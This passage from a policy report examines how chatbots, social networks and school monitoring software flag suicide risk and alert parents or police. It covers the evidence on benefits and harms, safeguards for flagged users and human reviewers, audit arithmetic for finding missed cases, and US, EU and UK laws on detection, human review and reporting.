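Wellness checks carry some of the same risks. Marks warns that they can lead to warrantless searches and violent confrontations, and can make the person's condition worse. Toomey, who once worked for the police at Cornell University, recalls that they made up much of the department's nightly work. He knew of none that had escalated dangerously, and is confident that some saved lives. A university force may not be typical, and neither Marks nor Toomey estimates how often the checks cause harm.

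Halsband and Heinrichs cite a disputed case that the New York Times reported in 2018. After Facebook alerted the authorities, a police officer made a woman undergo a mental health check, although she repeatedly said that she did not intend to harm herself. The officer faced a dilemma because a denial does not prove that someone is safe, but a company's flag can also make an honest denial hard to believe.

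A police record of the concern may also affect later encounters with police. *The role of digital and algorithm-based alert systems in policing*, a review of research, cites a study in which people with a mental health flag in police systems were more likely to face charges and spent longer in custody. Those flags did not come from social networks, and people with flags may have differed in other ways, so the finding is only a reason to look into the risk.

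#### Disclosures about sexuality and abuse

An alert about self-harm can reveal the reason for the distress. In the Vancouver documents, Bryan and Lurye found that alerts had potentially outed at least six students to school officials, because the students had written about being gay or transgender or struggling with their gender. In Durham, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023, although most staff had found it helpful. The Durham account is second-hand, but the students' own writing supports the Vancouver finding.

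A parent may also be the cause of the danger. Suppose a teenager writes, "I want to disappear every time I hear Dad's car." A reviewer who sees only the first four words might alert the father. Even if the notice omitted the conversation, he would know that his child had been confiding in someone and could demand to see what was said. In this case, more context would protect the teenager, because a reviewer who read the whole message could recognise that the father might be the danger.

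This example is invented, and these reports document no case of abuse that followed a company's alert. Such cases would be hard to find, since neither the parent nor the child is likely to report them. Meta's announcement of the new alerts does not cover what reviewers should do when the parent appears to be the threat.

#### People who stop confiding

Zoe Reiland, the Owasso student whose father asked about the laptop, stopped searching for anything personal on her school computer, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. A Vancouver counsellor who valued Gaggle said students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. The system's error counts don't include people who avoid it like this.

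The best figures on deterrence come from a survey about a different kind of moderation. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, by Marchant, Lewis and colleagues, reports a 2022 survey of 5,294 people about the stricter content rules that networks had introduced in 2019. About 95% of the respondents had a history of self-harm.

| Question | Result |
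|---|---|
| Do the restrictions make social media safer? | 50% said yes |
| Could they make someone feel bad or isolated? | 79% said yes |
| Did they change what you post? | 10% said yes |
| If a network removed your post because of visible scars, how did that affect you? | 90% said it was harmful or extremely harmful |

The last result, which covers about 1,000 people, suggests that many of the mistaken removals discussed earlier hurt the person who posted. But the 10% figure gives limited support to the fear that moderation silences people, since most respondents said they went on posting as before.

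Neither result applies directly to alerts. The researchers recruited volunteers, mostly girls and young women, and people who had left social media were less likely to respond. Having a parent or the police find out is also very different from having a post removed, and that threat could deter many more people.

### Whether intervention helps

School staff and companies can point to people they believe they helped. A former superintendent near Seattle told Bryan and Lurye about a middle school student, possibly a victim of trafficking, who asked for help by writing messages for staff to see through Gaggle. Such accounts are good evidence that monitoring can work in an individual case.

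Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that school monitoring measurably lowers suicide rates, and the RAND study they cite found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Shoib and colleagues concluded that large, well-designed studies were still needed to establish whether Facebook's algorithm reduces suicides.

Counting flagged people or police visits does not show how many lives the interventions saved. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, a review of detection models, warns against treating a model that recognises risk-related language as one that predicts a future attempt. Some people whom police visit would have survived anyway, and others may die later despite the visit. To count lives saved, researchers would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the intervention.

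The evidence is better for help that people seek themselves. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviewed nine studies of telephone crisis lines, and all found less suicidal distress after the call. But the callers had chosen to call, and some might have felt better later without the call. The finding supports showing a helpline number, which leaves the choice with the user, but it provides little evidence about the effects of an unexpected police visit.

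A referral is a poor measure of success because even people who ask for help often don't follow through. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study of 654 callers whom a US crisis line had referred to health care. About two weeks later, 42% had followed through, and those without insurance were less likely to have done so. The review rated the study as having a high risk of bias.

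Schools also need staff to respond to alerts. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND study, says that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors. Vancouver's latest three-year Gaggle contract cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counsellor. By buying the software instead of hiring a counsellor, the district might find more students in distress but would have one fewer person to talk to them.

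### A needless alert or silence

OpenAI and Meta would both rather alert some parents needlessly than stay silent. The strongest argument for this is that a family can recover from an awkward conversation but not from a death. Parents also cannot act on a risk they don't know about, and Sophie Rottenberg's family did not know how ill she was.

Confidentiality has limits in medicine as well. Axios notes that a human therapist would have had to report the danger one woman described to ChatGPT. Companies can also limit the damage by having a person check each flag and by keeping the conversation out of the notice. Black Enterprise's *Meta AI Expands Safety Provisions To Alert Parents If Teens Discuss Suicide* (2026) reports that Larry Magid, who runs the online safety group ConnectSafely, supports Meta's alerts. He believes teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if their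 child may be at risk.

Critics can answer that a false alarm may lead to a forced examination or out a teenager to a hostile parent, which is worse than an awkward conversation. These harms fall hardest on people who have the least support at home. Critics can also point out that a chatbot may be the only place where someone talks about suicide. If that person stops, they lose the helpline number and the encouragement to seek help, and nobody gets an alert.

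The two sides could agree on all of these values and still disagree about the facts, such as how much harm a false alarm does compared with the good a correct alert does. In the earlier example of a million users, acting when either of two reviewers was concerned reached 257 more people at risk than acting only when both were. It also caused 1,797 more false alarms, or about seven for each extra person reached.

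The looser rule is better only if one more correct alert does more good than seven false ones do harm. That is plausible when an alert leads to a short message to a sister whom the user chose as a contact, but much harder to accept when it leads to a police visit, at least until someone measures how those visits turn out.

The other disputed fact is how many people the alerts deter. The calculation assumes that users write the same things under both rules. If the looser rule caused 18% of the people at risk to stop writing about it, while the stricter rule deterred nobody, the looser rule would reach about 1,157 people instead of 1,411, about the same as the stricter rule's 1,154. If it deterred any more, a company using the looser rule would send far more alerts than under the stricter rule and reach fewer people in danger.

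## Safeguards for the people flagged and the people reviewing

Some people may stop writing about suicide because they fear what a flag will lead to. A company can lessen that fear by treating flagged people better, whatever its threshold for flagging.

### Notice that someone may read

If a service gives no notice, people confide in it without knowing that its staff may read their words, as the class in Durham did. A service can tell users when they sign up that trained staff may read messages that suggest danger, and tell them again when it flags something. OpenAI warns adults who have a trusted contact at that later point.

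A small study offers some evidence that telling people they are being moderated doesn't always drive them away. In *Experiences of moderation, moderators, and moderating by online users*, Haime, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 people aged 16 to 54 who had engaged with self-harm or suicide content online. Three of them used a self-harm support group on Facebook and liked its clear, friendly rules and close moderation. One said the group was honest about being moderated, so "you know where you stand". But two of the three were also volunteer moderators there, and people who choose a moderated group may react differently from people who learn that a stranger can read their chatbot conversations.

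Displaying a notice costs almost nothing. A company could test whether it deters users from mentioning suicide by introducing it in one region first and checking whether mentions fall there.

### A reason they can understand

People can't challenge a decision or avoid the same problem next time if they don't know the reason for the decision. One participant in Haime and colleagues' study had blog posts stuck as drafts and could only guess that a banned word was the cause. Another kept private pictures on Instagram as a record of their self-harm and how they had felt. Instagram removed some, citing only a violation, and left others. The participant lost part of the record and couldn't predict which pictures would be removed next.

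Such vagueness seems to be common. In the 2022 survey by Marchant and colleagues, 523 people answered a question about having an account suspended under self-harm rules. Only 34% had received a clear message about the reason, and 76% had found the suspension harmful. The survey did not test whether a clearer reason would have reduced the harm.

Samaritans' *Managing self-harm and suicide content online* (2020) asks platforms to explain why they removed a post, how to post again safely and where to find support. This advice draws on academic experts and personal experience, not on a trial. *Exploring safe moderation of online suicide and self-harm content*, from the health research centre NIHR Bristol BRC, reports on checks of Instagram, TikTok, Tumblr and the support app Tellmi. Researchers found unclear rules, broken links and no source of support for people who report harmful content or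 whose own content is reported.

After an alert, a useful explanation to the user would identify the message that prompted it, as in "We contacted your sister because of what you wrote on Tuesday about saying goodbye." Writing this might take a reviewer one minute. In the earlier example of a million weekly users, one reviewer upheld about 2,280 flags, so writing the explanations would take 38 hours a week, compared with 951 hours for the reviews.

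### A supportive tone

A moderator can make someone feel worse even while offering help. One participant in a study by Haime and colleagues wrote a short, despairing post on a forum. Moderators removed it and sent links to support, and the participant felt almost like a criminal.

Samaritans' *Communicating with users in distress* recommends addressing the person by username, reflecting back what they said and being clear about what the moderator can't do. Instead of "We removed your post for violating our self-harm policy", a platform might write:

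"Hi Sam, it sounds like this week has been very hard. We've hidden your post because the photo could upset other people who are struggling. You can repost the words without the photo. If you'd like to talk to someone now, these services are open all night."

Template messages are quick and consistent, but personal ones can address the person's actual problem. One participant who posted about struggling received a list of hotlines, when the problem was that they couldn't afford their home. Marchant and colleagues found that 53% of respondents thought the help platforms suggested wasn't relevant to them. About 80% said they would be more likely to accept help by text than by phone, so a text service is an obvious addition, although people don't always do what they say in a survey.

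Some platforms tell a user that somebody is worried about them. Two-thirds of the respondents thought this kind of message was helpful, but half thought it could make someone feel isolated or lonely. Public support can also be overwhelming. In one Facebook group, moderators replaced a participant's suicide note with a supportive post that tagged them. The many replies felt intrusive and made the participant feel guilty, and a private message from one person would have been easier to bear.

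### Appeal

On appeal, a different reviewer looks at the removed post and can restore it if the removal was a mistake. Samaritans wants platforms to suspend accounts only as a last resort, because an account may be someone's only source of support, and to tell suspended users how to appeal.

Users need a chance to object before a parent reads an alert, as the Alongside school chatbot allows, because an appeal afterward comes too late. In an emergency, there may be no time to ask the user first.

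A platform could also hide a post from everyone except its author. In Marchant and colleagues' survey, 85% of respondents wanted this option, which would have let the Instagram user keep their record. But 35% said seeing or sharing self-harm content worsened their mood, so keeping a post could hurt some authors.

A lack of appeals doesn't prove that a company makes few mistakes. Several participants in Haime and colleagues' study had not thought of reporting harmful posts when they were unwell. Some were absorbed in the material, and one was reluctant to report an image without first understanding the poster's circumstances. Appealing a decision about your own post probably takes at least as much energy as reporting someone else's. A company could recheck a sample of removals without waiting for complaints, and keep appeals open long enough for someone to recover from a crisis.

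### Correcting and deleting records

If a reviewer mistakes a novelist's draft for a suicide plan and alerts the novelist's brother, the company should tell him and anyone else who received the alert that it was a false alarm. It should also mark this on its record of the case so that the record doesn't mislead the next reviewer. If the alert went to a school or police force, the company can only ask them to correct their own records.

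Deleting records limits what a leak can expose. If reviewers dismiss a flag, a company could delete it after 30 days, which is Facebook's limit for low scores. It could keep records of alerts for a year in case of complaints, and only anonymous counts after that.

Deleting all records quickly would also be a problem, because courts may need them as evidence. For example, a court can test the Raine family's allegations about ignored flags only if the records survive. A company should pause deletion of the relevant records when it learns of a complaint, a lawsuit or a death.

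### Clinical training

Training should help reviewers tell a current crisis from an account of recovery, which school officials appear to have failed to do with the 13-year-old's essay. Samaritans' *Supporting staff wellbeing* recommends teaching moderators the platform's policies, how to respond to someone in crisis and how to look after themselves. It also asks companies to make sure that any outside contractors they use receive training and support of the same quality.

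Reviewers with clinical training also need enough information and authority to use it. *I Want to Be Stepping in More*, a study of clinically qualified moderators on mental health forums, found that they often didn't know who a user was, how serious the risk was or how the crisis ended. They had the skills to help but could only refer people to crisis services, because the forums were not set up to handle emergencies.

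Participants in Haime and colleagues' study disagreed about who should moderate. Some preferred people with personal experience of self-harm, who they thought would understand a post in context, while one wanted professionals or people with specific training. A company could employ both and have clinicians supervise. That would cost more than a one-off training course, but reviewers could ask for advice on difficult cases.

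### Responses that match the severity

An uncertain reviewer who can only do nothing or call the police risks a serious mistake either way. A graded system adds options between these two. The table shows one possible set of responses, adapted from Krishnan and colleagues' four levels.

| What the reviewer finds | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of suicide with no clear personal risk | Close the case and leave helpline details available | One reviewer |
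| Passive thoughts of suicide or serious distress | Send a private message offering support | One reviewer |
| Active thoughts with signs such as preparation | Alert a parent or chosen contact, unless that person may be a danger | One reviewer, with a clinician available |
| An attempt that is imminent or under way | Call the emergency services | Two reviewers, unless waiting would be dangerous |

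An error of one level then does less damage. If a reviewer places someone at the second level instead of the third, that person still gets a message, and if the reviewer chooses the third instead of the fourth, a relative still knows. But reviewers have more boundaries to disagree about, and the company needs people and procedures for each response.

### A second opinion before police are called

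An unnecessary police visit can do more harm than most other mistaken responses, so a second reviewer is most valuable when deciding whether to send police. In the example of a million users, requiring two reviewers to agree removed most of the remaining false alarms but also missed some real cases.

Combining the second opinion with graded responses can reduce that loss, because the company can still alert a contact if the second reviewer disagrees about calling the police. If reviewers wanted to call the police in 5% of the 2,280 cases they upheld each week, the second reviews would cover 114 cases and take under ten hours at five minutes each.

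To make the check worthwhile, the second reviewer should decide before seeing the first one's opinion, just as a reviewer might judge a case before seeing the software's assessment. The company also needs a time limit, so that the first reviewer can act alone if nobody answers within five minutes and an attempt may be under way.

### Minimum necessary context and access logs

A reviewer needs enough of the conversation to understand a message, but not automatic access to everything the person has written. The company could first show the flagged message and the ten messages on either side of it. To see more, the reviewer would choose a reason, such as "checking whether Friday is a moving date", before opening another day's messages. This takes a few seconds per case and would let a reviewer find an innocent explanation without reading unrelated conversations.

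Each time someone opened a file, an access log would record who they were, when and why they opened it, and what they saw. Logs help a company catch staff who look up a neighbour or a former partner, but only if somebody checks the logs. A supervisor could check a random sample of entries each week, and every case where an employee opened a file with no flag.

A log can't protect a file that anyone can open without identifying themselves, like the Vancouver documents, so access controls have to come first. The log also needs its own deletion date because it lists people who may have been suicidal.

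### Round-the-clock cover

Flagging a message at 2 a.m. achieves little if no one reviews it until 9 a.m. Samaritans advises sites that rely on human moderators to consider when, day or night, people are most likely to post harmful content. Sites should also prioritize reports about users who need urgent help.

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes about five people working 35 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping a second reviewer available at all times brings the total to about ten. A small service could employ one night reviewer and pay a clinician to be on call. Using staff in another time zone avoids night shifts, but they must understand the users' language and know which services are open in the users' area.

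### Protecting the reviewers

Reviewers who are exhausted or distressed are at risk themselves and may make worse decisions. The danger is especially clear among volunteers with personal experience. Three of Haime and colleagues' participants had become community moderators or administrators, mainly to help others. One withdrew from the work whenever their own mental health declined. Another harmed themselves after seeing a harmful post in the group they moderated, and wanted a professional to check on moderators regularly.

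Paid moderators show signs of strain too. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international entertainment company. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 17% of students in an earlier study that used the same scale. These moderators mostly dealt with hate speech and other harmful material, so the figure may not apply to people who review self-harm.

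#### Limits on exposure and rotation

In a survey by Spence and DeMarco, moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. They also reported more secondary trauma, meaning trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering. Those who saw distressing content even less often were scarcely better off than the weekly or monthly group. This suggests that giving reviewers several days away from such cases could help more than slightly shortening each day's exposure. But Spence and DeMarco surveyed everyone only once, and people who were already distressed may have found more of the content distressing.

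They recommend rotating moderators between types of content and requiring breaks. Moving moderators from self-harm content to violent videos would give them little rest. If each reviewer were limited to 20 hours of review a week, the company in the example of a million users would need 48 reviewers instead of 27. Reviewers could spend the rest of their working time on training, checking access logs or less distressing work.

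Samaritans says staff should view harmful content only when necessary and for as short a time as possible. For self-harm review, limiting reviewers' hours is safer than limiting how much of each conversation they may read, since rushing could cause them to miss an important message.

Companies also blur images or remove their colour. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from earlier research. In one study, 76 moderators reported more positive feelings after two weeks of greyscale images, while 37 who used blurred images reported fewer. Neither change reduced negative feelings. These tools may help with photographs on social networks, but reviewers can't blur messages they have to read.

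#### Counselling

The evidence on counselling and other support is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their employer's wellbeing services had less secondary trauma but not significantly less general distress. About 31% had at least some concern about confidentiality, and those moderators tended to be more distressed. An employer could use an outside counselling service that tells it nothing about individuals, though the survey can't show that this would reduce distress.

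A longer study, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), followed moderators at TaskUs, a company that provides moderation staff to other businesses. It began with 311 people who were offered resilience training during paid working hours, and between 80% and 90% attended. By comparison, 31% of the moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey never used their wellbeing services, so setting aside paid time may encourage people to take part.

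Only 131 people provided data at the final stage, after 11 to 16 months in the job. Their average secondary trauma score rose from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, a change that could be due to chance. Burnout rose slightly but statistically significantly, from 16.9 to 18.0.

These results are reassuring about the people who stayed in the study, but the 180 missing from the later figures started with a higher average trauma score, about 21.8. Some had joined too late for another survey, while others may have left because of the work. All of the researchers worked for TaskUs. The study also had no comparison group without the training, so it can't show whether the programme protected anyone.

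### An audit that can find missed cases

Many companies could check their reviewers' work by rereading flagged cases. This can reveal false alarms and cases that reviewers wrongly closed, but an audit also has to sample unflagged conversations to find people the software missed.

Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations in a week, each from a different person, and its software flags 2,000. Clinicians reread a random sample from three groups. The company mixes the conversations and hides the software's scores and the original reviewers' decisions, so the clinicians don't expect a flagged conversation to show danger.

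| Group | Conversations | Number reread | Judged at risk in the sample | Estimated total at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 400 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Scored just below the threshold | 8,000 | 400 | 20 | 400 |
| Scored lower | 90,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 180 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **1,800** | **222** | **1,580** |

The company estimates each total by multiplying the number of cases found in the sample by the number of conversations each sampled one represents. It sampled one in five flagged conversations, so 200 cases there give an estimate of 1,000. In the lowest group it sampled one in 90, so two cases give an estimate of 180.

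The flagged sample alone shows that precision is 50%. It would look the same whether the software had missed nobody or 5,000 people. With the other two samples, the company can estimate that the software missed 580 people and that its recall was 1,000 ÷ 1,580, or about 63%.

Suppose the original reviewers had closed 30 of the 200 real cases in the flagged sample. That suggests they closed 150 of the 1,000. The whole system would then have acted on 850 of the 1,580 people at risk, or 54%, even though a check of flagged cases alone would have shown reviewers catching 85%.

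The estimate for the lowest group is very rough because it depends on two conversations. A 95% confidence interval that accounts only for this uncertainty runs from about 20 to 650 missed people, which would put the software's recall between 49% and 70%. A larger sample would narrow the range. Pooling the results of monthly audits would too, provided the company hadn't changed the software.

Rereading 1,800 conversations would take 150 hours at five minutes each, or 300 hours if two clinicians read every one independently. It would also expose the conversations of 1,400 people whom the software had not flagged. Removing names would reduce the intrusion, but the company must be able to identify someone again if a clinician finds an emergency. The 22 unflagged people judged to be at risk need help, so the audit should take place within hours or days of the conversations.

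A company that audits itself can still choose which results to publish. The Molly Rose Foundation wants companies' transparency data to be subject to audit, with a duty of candour. An outside auditor could check how a company drew its sample without publishing any conversations.

### Error rates by language and group

High overall recall can hide poor recall for a minority of users. Suppose 1,000 people at risk use a service, 900 writing in English and 100 in Thai. If the software flags 765 of those writing in English and 35 of those writing in Thai, its overall recall is 80%, but its recall is 85% in English and only 35% in Thai.

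A random sample of all users would contain too few Thai conversations to detect the difference. The company would have to sample more of them and pay clinicians who read Thai. It should also report false alarms by language, because a low threshold could give one group good recall but many needless alerts.

Comparing groups by sexuality or religion is harder, since a company shouldn't build a list of gay users just to audit its software. It could instead write pairs of test messages that differ in one detail, such as whether a man mentions a boyfriend or a girlfriend, and see whether the scores change. These tests are inexpensive and don't expose anyone's messages, but invented messages may not reveal problems that occur in real conversations.

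### Following up what happened

A company can't learn whether its alerts helped just by auditing text, however well it does so. A week after an alert, it could ask the parent or contact whether they reached the person, whether the concern seemed real and whether the alert caused any harm. After a wellness check, it could ask the police whether the flagged person was safe and whether officers used force or took the person to hospital. The flagged person should have a chance to answer too, since a parent may be pleased with an alert that damaged their teenager's trust.

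Missing replies would limit what the company could learn. Suppose it sends 1,000 alerts and 400 recipients reply, 300 of whom (75%) say the alert was useful. The share of all recipients who found it useful could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the other 600 did, to 90%, if all of them did. The company could narrow this range by following up with a random sample of those who didn't reply.

Follow-up can intrude on a family that wants to be left alone, so people should be able to decline it. It could also give reviewers feedback they usually lack about what happened to the person. A supervisor or counsellor should tell reviewers the outcome, because sometimes the person will have died.

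## What the law requires of flagging, review and explanation

Most of those safeguards are voluntary. New US state laws require chatbot companies to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, but let them automate the whole response. European law gives people stronger rights to an explanation and human review, though mainly when a social network removes something they posted.

### Which services the laws cover

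California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how a company markets it.

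Adam's Law uses the same definition and adds protections for children. Lawmakers named it after Adam Raine. OpenAI, which his parents are suing, publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). California's governor signed the law on 10 September 2026. From 1 January 2027, companies must determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child. The crisis duties take effect on 1 July 2027.

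New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. By June 2026, 11 states had passed chatbot laws and Hawaii's was awaiting the governor's signature, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that all the enacted laws require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services.

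Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Oregon's definition is narrower than California's. It covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). A chatbot that never asked unprompted questions about emotional topics could fall outside it, even if a teenager regularly confided in it.

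None of these laws covers ordinary social network posts or school monitoring. The federal Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools that accept certain internet subsidies to monitor pupils' online activity, but it does not require them to look for suicide risk.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act may not fully cover private conversations with chatbots. Many of the DSA's duties apply to platforms that spread users' posts to the public, so they fit these conversations poorly. The British act covers search services and services where users can encounter one another's content. Ofcom, the British regulator, says this includes some chatbots, such as those that search several websites, but a chatbot that only talks privately with one user may fall outside the act. In February 2026, the British government announced plans to extend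 the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

### Detecting risk

New York has the clearest duty to detect. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), a company must make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer the user to a crisis service.

California's SB 243 indirectly requires much the same thing. A company must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content, and the protocol must include a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The company can hardly make that referral without first detecting the thoughts. The company must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation".

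The law does not define "evidence-based." Hanson knows of no scalable and highly accurate way to predict suicidal intent outside clinical settings (*Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Future of Privacy Forum). One company might therefore test its software against clinicians' grades, while another might buy a general moderation service and cite its overall accuracy, and both could call their methods evidence-based. The second would have a weaker case because such a service graded severity poorly in Krishnan and colleagues' test.

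Oregon also requires evidence-based methods and covers intent as well as thoughts. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral, the company must follow clinical best practice in deciding how to intervene further. Gluck points out that the law doesn't define this further intervention. Washington requires only "reasonable methods" but covers eating disorders.

Indirect statements are the hardest to fit into these rules. Hanson describes a test in which someone told a chatbot that they had been wondering about death, but not about how or when. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no helpline. Whether the company would have broken the law depends on whether the remark counts as an expression of suicidal thoughts, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

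#### Alerts to parents

Adam's Law adds a duty for emergencies. If a company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of a child's suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, and tell the child that it is doing so
- give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988, the US crisis line, or an equivalent service

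A company can therefore comply without alerting a parent. Not alerting a parent, as happened in Common Sense Media's tests, would not breach this rule if the child had a direct connection to a crisis line.

An earlier draft of the bill gave companies 12 hours to notify a linked parent, according to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires notice "as soon as practicable". That could mean less than 12 hours, but a parent would find it harder to prove that a company was late.

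If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable, even if it had earlier chosen the crisis line instead.

#### Europe's focus on content

Article 8 of the DSA rules out any general obligation for companies to monitor what users post. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks to people's physical and mental well-being, but the act leaves the methods largely to them.

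Article 18 requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. Attempting suicide is not generally a crime in the EU, so a farewell post would not normally trigger this duty. A post encouraging someone else's suicide might trigger it in countries where that is a crime.

The British act requires services to take more active measures against harmful content. They must take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering illegal content that encourages suicide, and since January 2026 this duty has also covered content that encourages serious self-harm. Services that children use must also protect them from legal material that promotes either. The act does not require services to find people at risk and send them help, so a platform could meet all these duties and still ignore the author of a farewell post.

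### Review by a person

Neither California law requires a person to review a flag. Adam's Law depends on what the company "determines", but doesn't specify whether a person or software decides. New York's duty to detect and refer doesn't require human review either. Washington's law expressly allows "automated or human-mediated responses".

California lawmakers considered making human review compulsory. According to a California State Assembly analysis, AB 1988 would have required a warning and a crisis referral the first time a user credibly expressed intent to harm themselves or others. If the user did so again within 72 hours, the company would have had to suspend the conversation until a human moderator reviewed it. The bill reached the state Senate in May 2026 (CalMatters, 2026), but neither SB 243 nor Adam's Law requires such a review.

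The bill would have guaranteed human review, but users would have been cut off while they waited for it. In the earlier example of an overloaded queue, that wait was more than five hours. A company would have needed enough reviewers to keep the wait short, or a way to keep helplines and safe replies available during the suspension.

In the EU, two laws provide for human review. One is the Digital Services Act (DSA), whose Article 20 gives users of most online platforms at least six months to complain about a removal or suspension. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not by automation alone. The original removal can still be fully automated.

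Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Displaying a helpline would probably not count as significant, but sending the police almost certainly would. If such a decision uses health data, the company needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The simplest way to avoid these restrictions is to have a person make the decision.

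The reviewer has to make a real decision, though. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, having a reviewer who approves nearly every flag after a few seconds might not satisfy Article 22. This gives companies in Europe a legal reason as well as a practical one to reduce automation bias.

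The United Kingdom loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept tighter limits on decisions that use health data. Ofcom's codes recommend that larger and riskier services employ enough moderators, train them, and set targets for speed and accuracy, but the codes do not require a person to look at every flag.

### Reasons for a decision

#### Reasons for the user

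Article 17 of the DSA requires a hosting service to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account for breaking its rules or the law. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule or law the service applied, whether software found the post or helped make the decision, and how to challenge the decision.

For the earlier recovery post, a statement might read: "Our software found your post of 3 May, and we removed it under our rule against promoting self-harm. The phrase 'since I last hurt myself' led to this decision. You can ask a person to review it." The author could then explain that the post was about recovery. But Article 17 does not require the platform to show which words raised the software's score, so a statement can meet the legal standard without accurately explaining why the software flagged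 the post.

The duty also covers only restrictions on content, payments, accounts and the service itself. Article 17 does not apply if a platform leaves a post online and asks the police to visit its author, so people can have a stronger right to an explanation when a platform deletes their photograph than when it requests a wellness check.

The GDPR fills part of this gap. Someone subject to a solely automated decision covered by Article 22 can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, the Court of Justice held that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be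 sufficient, which resembles the counterfactuals described earlier.

When a human reviewer makes a real decision, it is no longer solely automated, and the right to an explanation of its logic may not apply. The user can still ask for a copy of their personal data, which could include the flag and the reviewer's notes, but not necessarily an explanation of how the software reached its score.

Under Adam's Law, a company that alerts a parent must tell the child about the alert, but it does not have to tell either of them which message caused it. In Britain, users can complain when a service removes their content, and the service must take appropriate action if it finds it made a mistake. The Online Safety Act has no general equivalent of the EU's statement of reasons.

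#### Reasons for the reviewer

None of these laws gives reviewers a right to an explanation of the flags they review. Ofcom's recommendation on training and materials for moderators comes closest, but a company could follow it by teaching the rules thoroughly without telling reviewers why the software flagged a particular case. In the EU, Article 22 gives companies some reason to explain flags, because a reviewer who knows only the score will find it hard to make an independent decision.

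### Reporting errors

From 1 July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data.

A count of referrals does not measure accuracy. In the earlier example of a million weekly users, if each flag produced one referral, the company would report 11,410 referrals under the first setting and about 1,900 under the stricter one. A reader could not tell whether the lower number meant fewer people in danger, fewer false alarms or more missed cases.

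An earlier draft would have revealed somewhat more. According to a California Legislature analysis, it required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up the subject itself, and to undergo regular outside audits. The counts would not have shown how many detections were correct.

Oregon requires a public annual report on referrals, and Washington requires companies to publish the number of referrals with their protocols. Hanson warns that a company whose software misses indirect statements will struggle to report accurately. Even a correct count of its referrals would be a poor measure of how many users needed one.

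Adam's Law brings back audits to protect children. Companies must have an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before releasing their first chatbot if that is later, and generally every two years after that. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The auditor must describe how the company tested whether its protections work, but the law doesn't require a figure for recall or precision, and the public will see only a high-level summary.

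Article 15 of the DSA requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of the software they use for moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language and to describe their moderators' qualifications, language skills and support. These disclosures could reveal, for example, that a platform had few moderators who read Latvian.

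A company's reported error rate depends on what it counts as an error. Suppose software removes 100,000 posts, 2,000 authors complain and the company restores 1,000 posts. The company could report an error rate of 1% of all removals, although half of the removals that users challenged were wrong. Neither figure includes harmful posts that the software missed, or wrongly removed posts whose authors never complained.

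### Limits on using the data

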